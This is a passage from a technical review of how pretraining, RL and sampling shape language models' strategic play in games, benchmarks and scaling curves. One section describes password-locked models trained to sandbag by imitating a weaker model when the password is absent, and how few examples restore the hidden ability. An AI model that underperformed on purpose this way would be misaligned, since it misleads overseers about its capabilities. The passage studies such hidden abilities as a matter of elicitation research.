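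In the base versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B, internal beliefs were also usually more accurate than stated ones. The models therefore have some information about opponents before post-training, and post-training could elicit better play by teaching them to use it. The researchers did not measure how well the base models acted on their beliefs.

### RL-like answers from a base model

Changing only how a model's answers are sampled is a cleaner test of elicitation, because it adds no examples or strategic advice. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RL in this way. If p(y) is the probability that the base model gives the whole answer y, their method aims to draw answers with probability proportional to

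p(y)^α

with α set to 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the reweighting formula with the logarithm of p(y) as the reward and β equal to 1/3, so the model's own probabilities take the place of a checker.

The usual way to make a model less random is to lower its temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. This can give very different results from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. If we sharpen only the choice of first word, by raising each probability to the fourth power (α = 4) and rescaling, the model picks the second opening 84% of the time. If we sharpen the probabilities of whole answers in the same way, it picks the first opening 84% of the time, because that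 opening leads to the most likely answer.

No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the target by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens. The software then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps either the old or the new version, depending on how probable each is under the target and how likely the model is to produce each from the other. After ten attempted rewrites, the model writes the next block.

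The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

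On MATH500, lowering the base model's temperature raised single-attempt accuracy by two-thirds as much as GRPO did, and the new method raised it by 87% as much. Most of this RL run's gain in single-attempt accuracy was therefore available from the base model. With many attempts per problem, the new method solved about as many problems as ordinary sampling from the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer. The new method needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

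The comparison covers fairly small models and RL on one set of mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that sampling can replace longer or more varied training. The sampling method also seems to work less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling, while always taking the most likely next token solved 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.8%, ordinary sampling 9.6%, and always taking the most likely token 13.3%.

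Later versions of the method reduce the computation it needs or change its goal. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting at points where the model is uncertain, and describes a second version that uses a separate reward model to judge answers. This version is weaker evidence of elicitation because the reward model adds judgement from outside the fixed model.

None of these studies tested games, where sharpening could hurt performance. The most probable move is often just the most common one. In matching pennies, a model that shows heads 60% of the time would show it 84% of the time after sharpening with α = 4, which would make it easier to exploit. RL can correct such a bias if the opponent exploits it, but a sampler that relies only on the model's own probabilities cannot.

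### How few examples restore a hidden ability

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a handful of examples can't teach it much. Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiment shows how little training it can take to restore an ability the model certainly has. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password.

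For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

RL was less dependable. In one version, the model answered 640 problems per round for 50 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers from each round. This restored most of the hidden coding ability. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so poor at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reinforce. The password would still have revealed the ability, so RL failing to improve a model doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

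These results give a rough way to tell eliciting an ability from teaching one. If ten examples produce a large and general improvement, they have almost certainly elicited something the model had already learned. Needing many examples is weaker evidence of teaching, since even a hidden ability sometimes took hundreds of examples to recover. The chess model C1-4B learned from about 40,000 explanations, far more than that, which looks more like teaching. But nobody has reported how well it would have done with ten or a hundred.

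Abilities that a model has never used well may be harder to bring out than ones researchers have just trained and locked. In a smaller experiment, models trained from scratch to hide an ability took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also recovered hidden abilities through training, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

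Greenblatt and colleagues' main tasks did not include any games. To get a baseline for strategic capabilities, researchers could lock a model that plays chess or negotiates well, then count the examples needed to restore its performance. If a base model needed far more examples to reach the same standard, the extra training would probably be teaching it something new.

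## Comparing finished models in games

Most measurements of strategic ability come from finished models, which have been through every stage of training. Comparing these models is easy and can include the strongest commercial systems, whose developers don't release base models. But two finished models usually differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and how much they write before answering. Few comparisons hold all but one of these factors fixed, so most can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

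### Size, code and prompting in 2024

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, had language models play ten well-known games, including tic-tac-toe, Nim, Kuhn poker, an auction and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of players met 50 times in each game and took turns going first. The score is

(own points − opponent's points) ÷ (total points)

The score runs from −1 to 1. In a game with a winner and a loser, a score of 0.13 means winning 56.5% of matches and −0.20 means winning 40%. The table shows average scores against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

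| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 70 billion | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama Instruct | 34 billion | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 6.7 billion | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek LLM chat | 67 billion | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek LLM chat | 7 billion | −0.08 |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | −0.20 |

Size explains little of this ranking. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are the same size, but their scores differ by 0.24, which is most of the range in the table. CodeLlama has half as many parameters as Llama 2 but did much better.

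Duan and colleagues conclude that pretraining on code greatly helps strategic reasoning. The Llama results fit this, although the two models also had different instruction tuning. The DeepSeek results are weaker evidence because the small coding model beat the large chat model by only 0.02 overall and did worse in games without chance or hidden information (−0.14 against 0.10).

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3's score by 0.03 and GPT-3.5-turbo's by 0.02, left GPT-4's unchanged and lowered CodeLlama's by 0.08. One reason may be that the models often didn't follow their plans. When the researchers examined 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand, the most common mistake was to describe a reasonable plan and then choose a move that didn't fit it. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, every model lost almost every match to a standard tree-search program.

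These scores no longer describe current models. The models were trained before developers introduced large-scale RL on reasoning, and each answer could contain at most 1,024 tokens. The games were also famous, so a model could do well by remembering published advice.

### What size changed and what tuning changed

A cleaner test of size uses models from one family. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, Teo (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the randomness of sampling, the numerical precision of the weights and the wording of the prompt, for 360 combinations in all.

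One of the two games was a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 but earns the group 1.6. A player who cares only about their own payoff contributes nothing, while people typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less each round.

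Instruction-tuned models contributed more than untuned models, by 0.120 on the study's standardised scale in the first round and by 0.080 in the second half of the game. Model size had no clear effect on the first round, but larger models contributed 0.031 less in the second half, slightly closer to the equilibrium of contributing nothing.

Contributing less always earns a player more in a given round, so tuning made the models worse at maximising their own payoffs. This is probably because tuning made them more inclined to cooperate rather than less capable, though some base models may also have failed to follow the instructions.

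Larger models also responded more to other players. Teo told models the average contribution of the other players and asked for their own. For each extra token that the others gave, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on the sampling temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70. People who cooperate conditionally add about 0.5 to 0.7. Giving nothing still earns a player the most, although Teo calls the models' behavior a best response. The result is therefore better evidence that larger models take other players into account than that they respond profitably.

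The other game was the two-thirds contest. At three of the five temperatures, guesses fell steadily from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, as they would if larger models reasoned more deeply. But this pattern leaves out the 3-billion and 32-billion models, and the other four would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

The two exceptions show how fragile such measurements can be. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 with four-bit weights, 44.5 with eight-bit weights and 39.2 with sixteen-bit weights. A researcher who tested only the four-bit version would have concluded that the model was playing close to the equilibrium. The 32-billion model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which is less than one step of reasoning on the usual scale, which starts from 50. But it may have taken two steps of a different kind of reasoning. The target can never exceed two-thirds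 of 100, or 66.67, so no sensible player guesses above that. If everybody knows this, nobody should guess above two-thirds of 66.67, or 44.44.

### Why some models defect in the last round

In a game with a known last round, cooperating in that round can't earn any cooperation later, so a self-interested player should defect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning is called backward induction.

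Teo found no sign of it. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing at every temperature but one. The instruction-tuned version gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but smaller models and all the base models behaved the same in both cases. Teo concludes that the model had learned a general association between open-ended games and cooperation but did not infer what its position in the game implied.

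Some more capable models do defect at the end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with prompts that stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated in repeated social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games.

| Model | First round | Last round |
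|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99–100% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then stopped completely, which is good evidence that it took account of the approaching end. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, so its defection is not good evidence of this.

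Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models more capable than the Qwen models in the study. That may be part of the explanation, but Anthropic's Claude models are also far more capable than the Qwen models and still cooperated in most last rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but allows that Claude may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

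The fall in Claude's cooperation may have been a response to its opponents' defections, unrelated to the end of the game. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. If about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, these response rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. Its opponents included programs that always defect or that retaliate permanently.

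A model that cooperates in the last round may be unable to infer that defection gives a higher payoff, or it may infer this and cooperate anyway. Cooperation also depends on the setting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments in which recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning switched on. Like a last round, such a game offers no future reward for cooperating, but it also has no history of cooperation to continue.

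In Affonso's results, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. These shifts are too large and inconsistent to treat cooperation as a measure of strategic ability. Some comparisons are also uneven, because the nine frontier models played only fixed programs, once per condition, while the other sixteen also played one another.

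### Models trained to reason

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) compared three standard models with three that their developers had trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each model 100 times for a guess in the two-thirds contest, then changed the fraction to a half and to four-thirds. They also used a two-player guessing game in which each player has a different range and multiplier. For example, the first player chooses from 100 to 900 and aims for half the second player's guess, while the second chooses from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's.

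The table gives the estimated average number of reasoning steps. The estimates use a variant of the level-k model in which players expect a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels, not just the level below their own.

| Model | Two-thirds | One-half | Four-thirds | Two-player game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0 | not tested |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
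| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0 | 1.51 |

The reasoning models led clearly in the half version and the two-player game. In the familiar two-thirds version, each beat the standard model from the same developer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher estimate than Google's reasoning model.

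With a multiplier of four-thirds, the same reasoning leads up from 50 towards an equilibrium of 100. All the models did poorly in this version. In the table, only o1-preview's estimate is above 0, but a separate estimate with the ordinary level-k model showed some strategic play among the reasoning models and none among the standard ones. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. If so, some of their apparent depth of reasoning in the standard contest came from familiarity with it.

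In the two-player game, the first obstacle for two of the standard models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, was arithmetic rather than predicting the opponent. Even when told exactly what the opponent had guessed, they almost always failed to calculate the best reply, so Kader and Lee left them out of the main test.

The results were mixed in a third game, in which each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20. Players receive what they ask for, plus 20 if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. Kader and Lee count 20 as level 0, 19 as level 1, and so on. Most people played at level 2 or 3. Google's reasoning model did about as well, but the other two reasoning models often chose 20 or played in a way the researchers classed as random.

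A deeper level isn't necessarily better in this game. Asking for 20 guarantees 20. Asking for 19 earns the same on average only if the opponent asks for 20 exactly 5% of the time, because 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. Repeating the calculation for lower numbers gives an equilibrium in which players choose 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Against such a player, every number from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average, so a model that always asks for 20 could not earn more by choosing differently. A deeper level isn't necessarily better in the two-thirds contest either, because a player who reasons much further than the others guesses too low to win.

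Kader and Lee think RL on reasoning is the most likely cause of the reasoning models' lead. That is plausible, but the pairs also differ in other ways. Claude 4 Sonnet is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had its own pretraining, and the reasoning models wrote more before answering. Kader and Lee also expect later standard models to reason strategically, because developers may train them on the output of reasoning models, which would make the two groups harder to distinguish.

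### A weak link between size and payoff

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, measured success by payoff instead of depth. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Every pair played each of five one-round games 300 times. Across all the games, model size and payoff had a correlation of only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With ten models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

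The games differed greatly in how well they separated the models. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Game | Lowest score | Highest score | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 69.6 | 87.5 | Granite 4.1 3B |
| Colonel Blotto | 48.5 | 50.6 | Granite 4.1 3B |
| Cournot duopoly | 7.8 | 48.9 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Stag hunt | 56.1 | 77.2 | Qwen3.5 35B |
| Vickrey auction | 69.4 | 74.3 | Granite 4.1 3B |

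In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. The smallest Granite model always did this, so larger models could not play better. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the scores were too close together for size to matter much.

In Chicken, each player can dare or back down, and both do badly if both dare. The scores mostly reflect which choice a model is inclined to make. The Granite models with 3 and 30 billion parameters never dared and scored about 87, while the one with 8 billion dared 96% of the time and scored 69.6.

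Model size mattered most in the Cournot duopoly, where its correlation with the score was 0.66. In this game, two firms choose how much to produce, and higher output lowers the price for both, so each firm has to weigh extra sales against a lower price and anticipate the other's output. The score rose with every step up in size within the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but not within Granite. Even in this game, part of the difference in scores came from inclination, because the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back.

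Mammadli and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to tell two models apart. The share of pairs they could separate levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing, many more than the few that are often enough for question-and-answer tests. Studies of strategic play that use fewer runs may therefore rank models partly by luck.

### Fifty newly generated games

The games in these studies are well known, and many are simple enough for a small model to play well. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a program that generates new two-player betting games. Like poker, the games involve hidden cards and bluffing, but they add features such as auctions, card swaps, secret roles and rules that apply only in certain situations.

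In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, puts three of their ten chips into the pot, and bets for up to two rounds. Between rounds, a player can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Later events depend on who holds a pair or a king. The final hand's score is the total value of its cards, plus a bonus for a pair of jacks and minus a penalty for each king.

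The program tried 12,351 designs and kept 2,000 that were playable and reasonably fair. The researchers then chose 50 that differed from each other as much as possible. Models could not have memorised solutions to these games, though they could use general knowledge about poker, probability and bluffing.

Twelve models played a total of 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three more played in September. Each match was a single deal, after which the models swapped seats and played again under the same conditions. They had no information about who their opponent was or what had happened in earlier deals.

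The table gives each model's estimated strength in chips per game, with the average of all twelve set to zero. The difference between two models' strengths is the expected gap in their chip gains. If one wins 3 chips from the other, the gap is 6, because one gains 3 and the other loses 3.

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
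| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

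The order of the top few models is uncertain, but Llama 3.3 is clearly the worst. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat this older 70-billion-parameter model by an average of 2.54 chips over 700 pairs of deals. That is twice the gap between the best model and the second-worst. An earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama had come close to GPT-4 in GTBENCH.

Harder games separated the models more. The researchers measured "temporal contingency", which is how much the best choice now depends on hidden cards and later play. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 chips in the third with the most. Higher stakes account for some of this. On the eight hardest games by a combined measure, the gap in chips was 1.7 times the overall gap, but only 1.35 times after adjusting for stakes.

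The ranking was similar in other games. Strengths from the 50 games predicted the order of the models in ten new betting games (rank correlation 0.96) and in ten generated games without betting (0.83). The researchers then built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. For these six combined, the correlation was 0.95.

A model that is better at everything would also do well in all these games, so Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which models' answers people prefer. The correlation with the six games was still 0.90. With only ten models, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1, but the result suggests the tournament measured something more specific than general quality.

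### Comparison with perfect play

For 27 of the 50 games, the researchers calculated an equilibrium strategy and had ten models play against it. Five frontier models nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88.

Breaking even with an equilibrium player is a lower standard than it sounds because, as in matching pennies, such a player doesn't exploit predictable habits. The strongest models in GENSTRAT almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, while an equilibrium strategy often requires choosing at random. GENSTRAT estimates that the top models would lose only about 0.06 chips per deal from this habit if the rest of their play matched the equilibrium.

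The researchers also checked 66,306 individual decisions. On the easiest third of the games, 98% of the frontier models' moves lost nothing against an equilibrium opponent, compared with 89% for the weakest models. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra's overall figure was 99.1%. But the researchers could score only two of the 16 hardest games, because the others were too large to solve.

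A small game with a jack, a queen and a king shows how equilibrium play can lose chips. The rules revealed who held the queen. In equilibrium, a player holding the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13, and the player with the queen does equally well by folding or calling. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3, but Llama always called with the queen. A player who knew this would never have bluffed, whereas Astra did and lost six chips each time.

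### Knowing the opponent and thinking longer

To test how much such knowledge helps, Shadarevian and colleagues had three language models write complete strategies for 20 of the games as programs. Other models then played against these programs, in some matches with the opponent's whole strategy in the prompt and in others without it.

Seeing the strategy improved results by an average of 0.72 chips per game. In five games, the researchers could also measure how well each model exploited the program, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best).

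| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two frontier models responded almost perfectly once they knew the opponent's strategy (scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error). Their remaining weakness in these games was guessing what the opponent would do. Llama gained nothing by this measure, so it seems to have struggled to work out a response even with full information. Sobotka and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Llama 3.1, which had useful information about its opponents but failed to act on it.

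The thinking budget had a less certain effect. The researchers ran four models at low and high settings against the same opponents on the same deals. The high setting improved results by 0.53 chips per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from just three games. All four estimates are positive, but they are too imprecise to show how much of a frontier model's strength depends on thinking longer.

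Another language model rated the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. In games where private information mattered most, more reasoning about the player's own cards was associated with higher winnings. So was more planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such association, perhaps because a player has little chance to learn how the opponent plays in a single deal. The tournament is therefore a better test of planning with hidden information than of adapting to a particular opponent.

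### Why the studies seem to disagree about size

Llama 3.3 70B's ranking depended heavily on the test. It finished last by a wide margin in GENSTRAT, but it had the second-highest average of the ten models that Mammadli and colleagues tested if their five games count equally. Those games were short and had simple rules, and the other nine models were all open models with at most 35 billion parameters. GENSTRAT had rulebooks of roughly 8,600 to 39,000 characters and included the strongest commercial models.

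A larger model can outperform a smaller one only in games where the smaller one has room to improve. There is plenty of room in the Cournot duopoly and the harder generated games, but a model that already bids correctly in a Vickrey auction can't do any better.

The studies also count different things as success. Moving towards equilibrium means contributing less in the public goods game and guessing lower in the two-thirds contest, but neither change guarantees a higher payoff against real opponents. Payoffs also depend on a model's inclinations, such as whether it dares in Chicken, and these don't change steadily with model size.

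"Larger" also means something different in each study. In Teo's experiment, it means a larger member of one family with similar training. When researchers compare families, differences in data and post-training can easily matter more than parameter count, as with Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3. The same was true on a small scale for the chess models trained from scratch, where extra parameters helped little without enough training games. Together, the results are compatible with a real benefit from size in harder games, but they don't support using parameter count to predict how two unrelated models will rank.

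### Dividing a gain between pretraining and post-training

Gemma 4's advantage over Llama 3.3 could have come from better pretraining, better post-training or both. Testing the two base models would help, but it might not give a single split between pretraining and post-training, because post-training can add more to one base model than to another.

Suppose researchers could combine an old and a new base model with an old and a new method of post-training, and got these scores:

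| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 0 | 1 |
| New base model | 1 | 3 |

The new post-training and the new base model each add 1 point if the researchers change them first and 2 points if they change them second. Both orders correctly account for the total gain of 3 points, and the extra point comes from the combination. The chess experiments suggest that such combinations matter, since models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. A comparison of finished models gives only the scores of 0 and 3.

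This affects some studies' explanations. Affonso found that models had similar scores for coordination and depth of reasoning but very different rates of cooperation, and suggests that the similarities come from pretraining and the differences from each developer's post-training. This is reasonable, and Teo's results give it some support, because instruction tuning changed cooperation within a single model family. But Affonso tested no base models, and developers' pretraining data also differ. Different companies' post-training may also teach similar reasoning skills. Kader and Lee attribute the lead of reasoning models to RL, and their explanation has the same problem.

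Even Teo's comparison of base and tuned models can't show whether tuning elicits or creates strategic capabilities. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more in open-ended games, but its base version did not. Tuning may have taught the model to treat open-ended games differently, or it may only have taught the model to apply what it had learned in pretraining to the task in the prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the base model a few completed games as examples and checking whether it then cooperates more in open-ended games.

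A fuller test would have versions of one open model from each stage of its training, from the base model through SFT to RL, play the same games with the same thinking budget. GENSTRAT's generator could supply games that none of the versions had seen. The base model would need example deals to show it the format, and researchers would have to score it over many complete games.

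## Whether scale alone is expected to close the gap

Comparisons of finished models can't show what would happen if developers kept enlarging their base models and never trained them on games. People arguing about scale (the parameters, data and computation used in pretraining) often confuse three questions: whether a larger base model plays better before any post-training, whether it gains more from the same post-training, and whether a large enough model would reach expert play with no strategic training.

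Scale can improve a base model without closing the gap between it and its post-trained version. If scale added 20 points to each model's score, the base model would play better but the gap would stay the same.

Larger models probably play better before strategic training, at least in games that leave them room to improve. Extra parameters helped the small chess models when there were enough games to learn from, and GENSTRAT's harder games separated models more than its easy ones. But those models had all received some post-training, so this is only indirect evidence about base models. Size also predicted performance poorly across model families.

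### Three views of where strategic skill comes from

Some researchers think pretraining supplies nearly everything that matters. Lambert's account of post-training as elicitation is close to this view, and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is a stronger version of it. To predict strong players' moves well, a model has to learn something about what makes a move good. On this view, larger base models should need less and less help. A few example games in the prompt, or a better sampling method, should recover most of what RL adds, as Karan and Du's sampling method did on one mathematics test. This view would be weaker if a modestly sized RL-trained model kept beating much larger base models at newly invented games, even when the base models had the best available prompts and sampling methods.

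David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, take nearly the opposite position in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits and that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their best evidence comes from games. Silver's team at DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, without human games, and beat the strongest programs of its time.

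If language models must learn from their own experience to close the gap, a base model's play should level off near the standard of the games in its training text, while self-play should carry it further. A base model that reached expert level in unfamiliar games with no reward-based training would be strong evidence against this view. AlphaZero, which also used a search algorithm, shows that experience can be enough in a board game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but not that experience is necessary. Negotiation may also be different, because an agent that practises only with copies of itself isn't rewarded for learning how people respond.

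A third possibility is that pretraining and experience have to grow together. The clearest evidence is the joint law that Li and colleagues fitted to their chess models, since models with more pretraining started ahead and improved faster during RL. If so, neither stage can fully replace the other. This view would be wrong if the same RL added as much to a badly pretrained model as to a well pretrained one, or if enough RL let the badly pretrained model catch up.

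### Applying RL before pretraining has finished

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models gain more from the same RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies of it during training. They then trained each copy with GRPO, either directly or after SFT on worked solutions.

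After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL did about as well as SFT followed by RL. The early scores somewhat overstate the benefit, though, because they come from runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs didn't improve at all, depending on the random seed.

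Direct RL was less effective than SFT on harder competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pretraining. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter model before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. They then returned to the 1-billion-parameter model and added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining data. With this change, the gain from RL was substantially larger, and direct RL matched SFT.

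In this experiment, the larger model started out better but benefited no more from RL, while adding relevant data increased the benefit. Similarly, in the chess results, ten times more data sped up improvement more than ten times more parameters did. This suggests that, for strategic games, adding game records and analysis to pretraining could matter more than adding parameters. But Bansal and colleagues compared only two model sizes. They also had no control with 10 billion extra tokens of general text, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the subject matter and how much from the amount of data.

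They also report that direct RL raised the share of GSM8K problems solved within 32 attempts, whereas RL after SFT slightly lowered it. They conclude that the narrowing Yue and colleagues found is largely an effect of SFT. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' main comparison, which found narrowing when RL was applied directly to base models. One possible explanation is that the Qwen base models had already been trained on many worked solutions in mid-training. Another is that 32 attempts are too few to show the narrowing, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the RL versions.

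On primary-school problems, SFT alone beat direct RL with 8 or 32 attempts when Bansal and colleagues used about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one. Even on problems this easy, practice through RL did not replace varied examples.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies something closer to a strategic choice. In its pretraining corpus, an agent opens chests with a familiar key, which usually works, but sometimes has to switch to another tool. When switches made up 1 in 23 decisions in the corpus, the model learned to switch after the key failed in 9 of 10 RL runs that sampled small groups of answers. RL closed 83% of the gap between the pretrained model and the best possible policy.

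When the switch was rarer, RL strengthened the model's existing habit and left it worse off than no RL. A player needs much the same skill to abandon a favourite plan after a good reply from the opponent. If the result carries over to games, the same RL training could improve one model and reinforce another's bad habits, depending on how often each had seen a player change course.

### Why a short RL run can't locate the ceiling

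Even when RL does help, its gains eventually level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how. They describe a run with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL computation, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows without limit. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

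While C is still much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately

(A − R0) × (C ÷ C_mid)^B

A run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can therefore look the same as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. The table shows two invented runs with B set to 2. One can gain at most 30 percentage points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other can gain at most 60 points and has its midpoint at about 14,100 GPU-hours.

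| GPU-hours | Gain with the lower ceiling | Gain with the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 5,000 | 6.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 15.0 points | 20.0 points |
| 50,000 | 28.8 points | 55.6 points |

At 5,000 GPU-hours, ordinary noise could easily hide the difference between the two runs, although one will end up gaining twice as much as the other. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their own, much longer runs three times, the estimated ceiling had a margin of error of about 2 points.

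A curve with a ceiling can fit the data well even if no ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted its runs with both an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a line that rises forever with the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the observed part almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears so late that most RL runs stop before reaching it.

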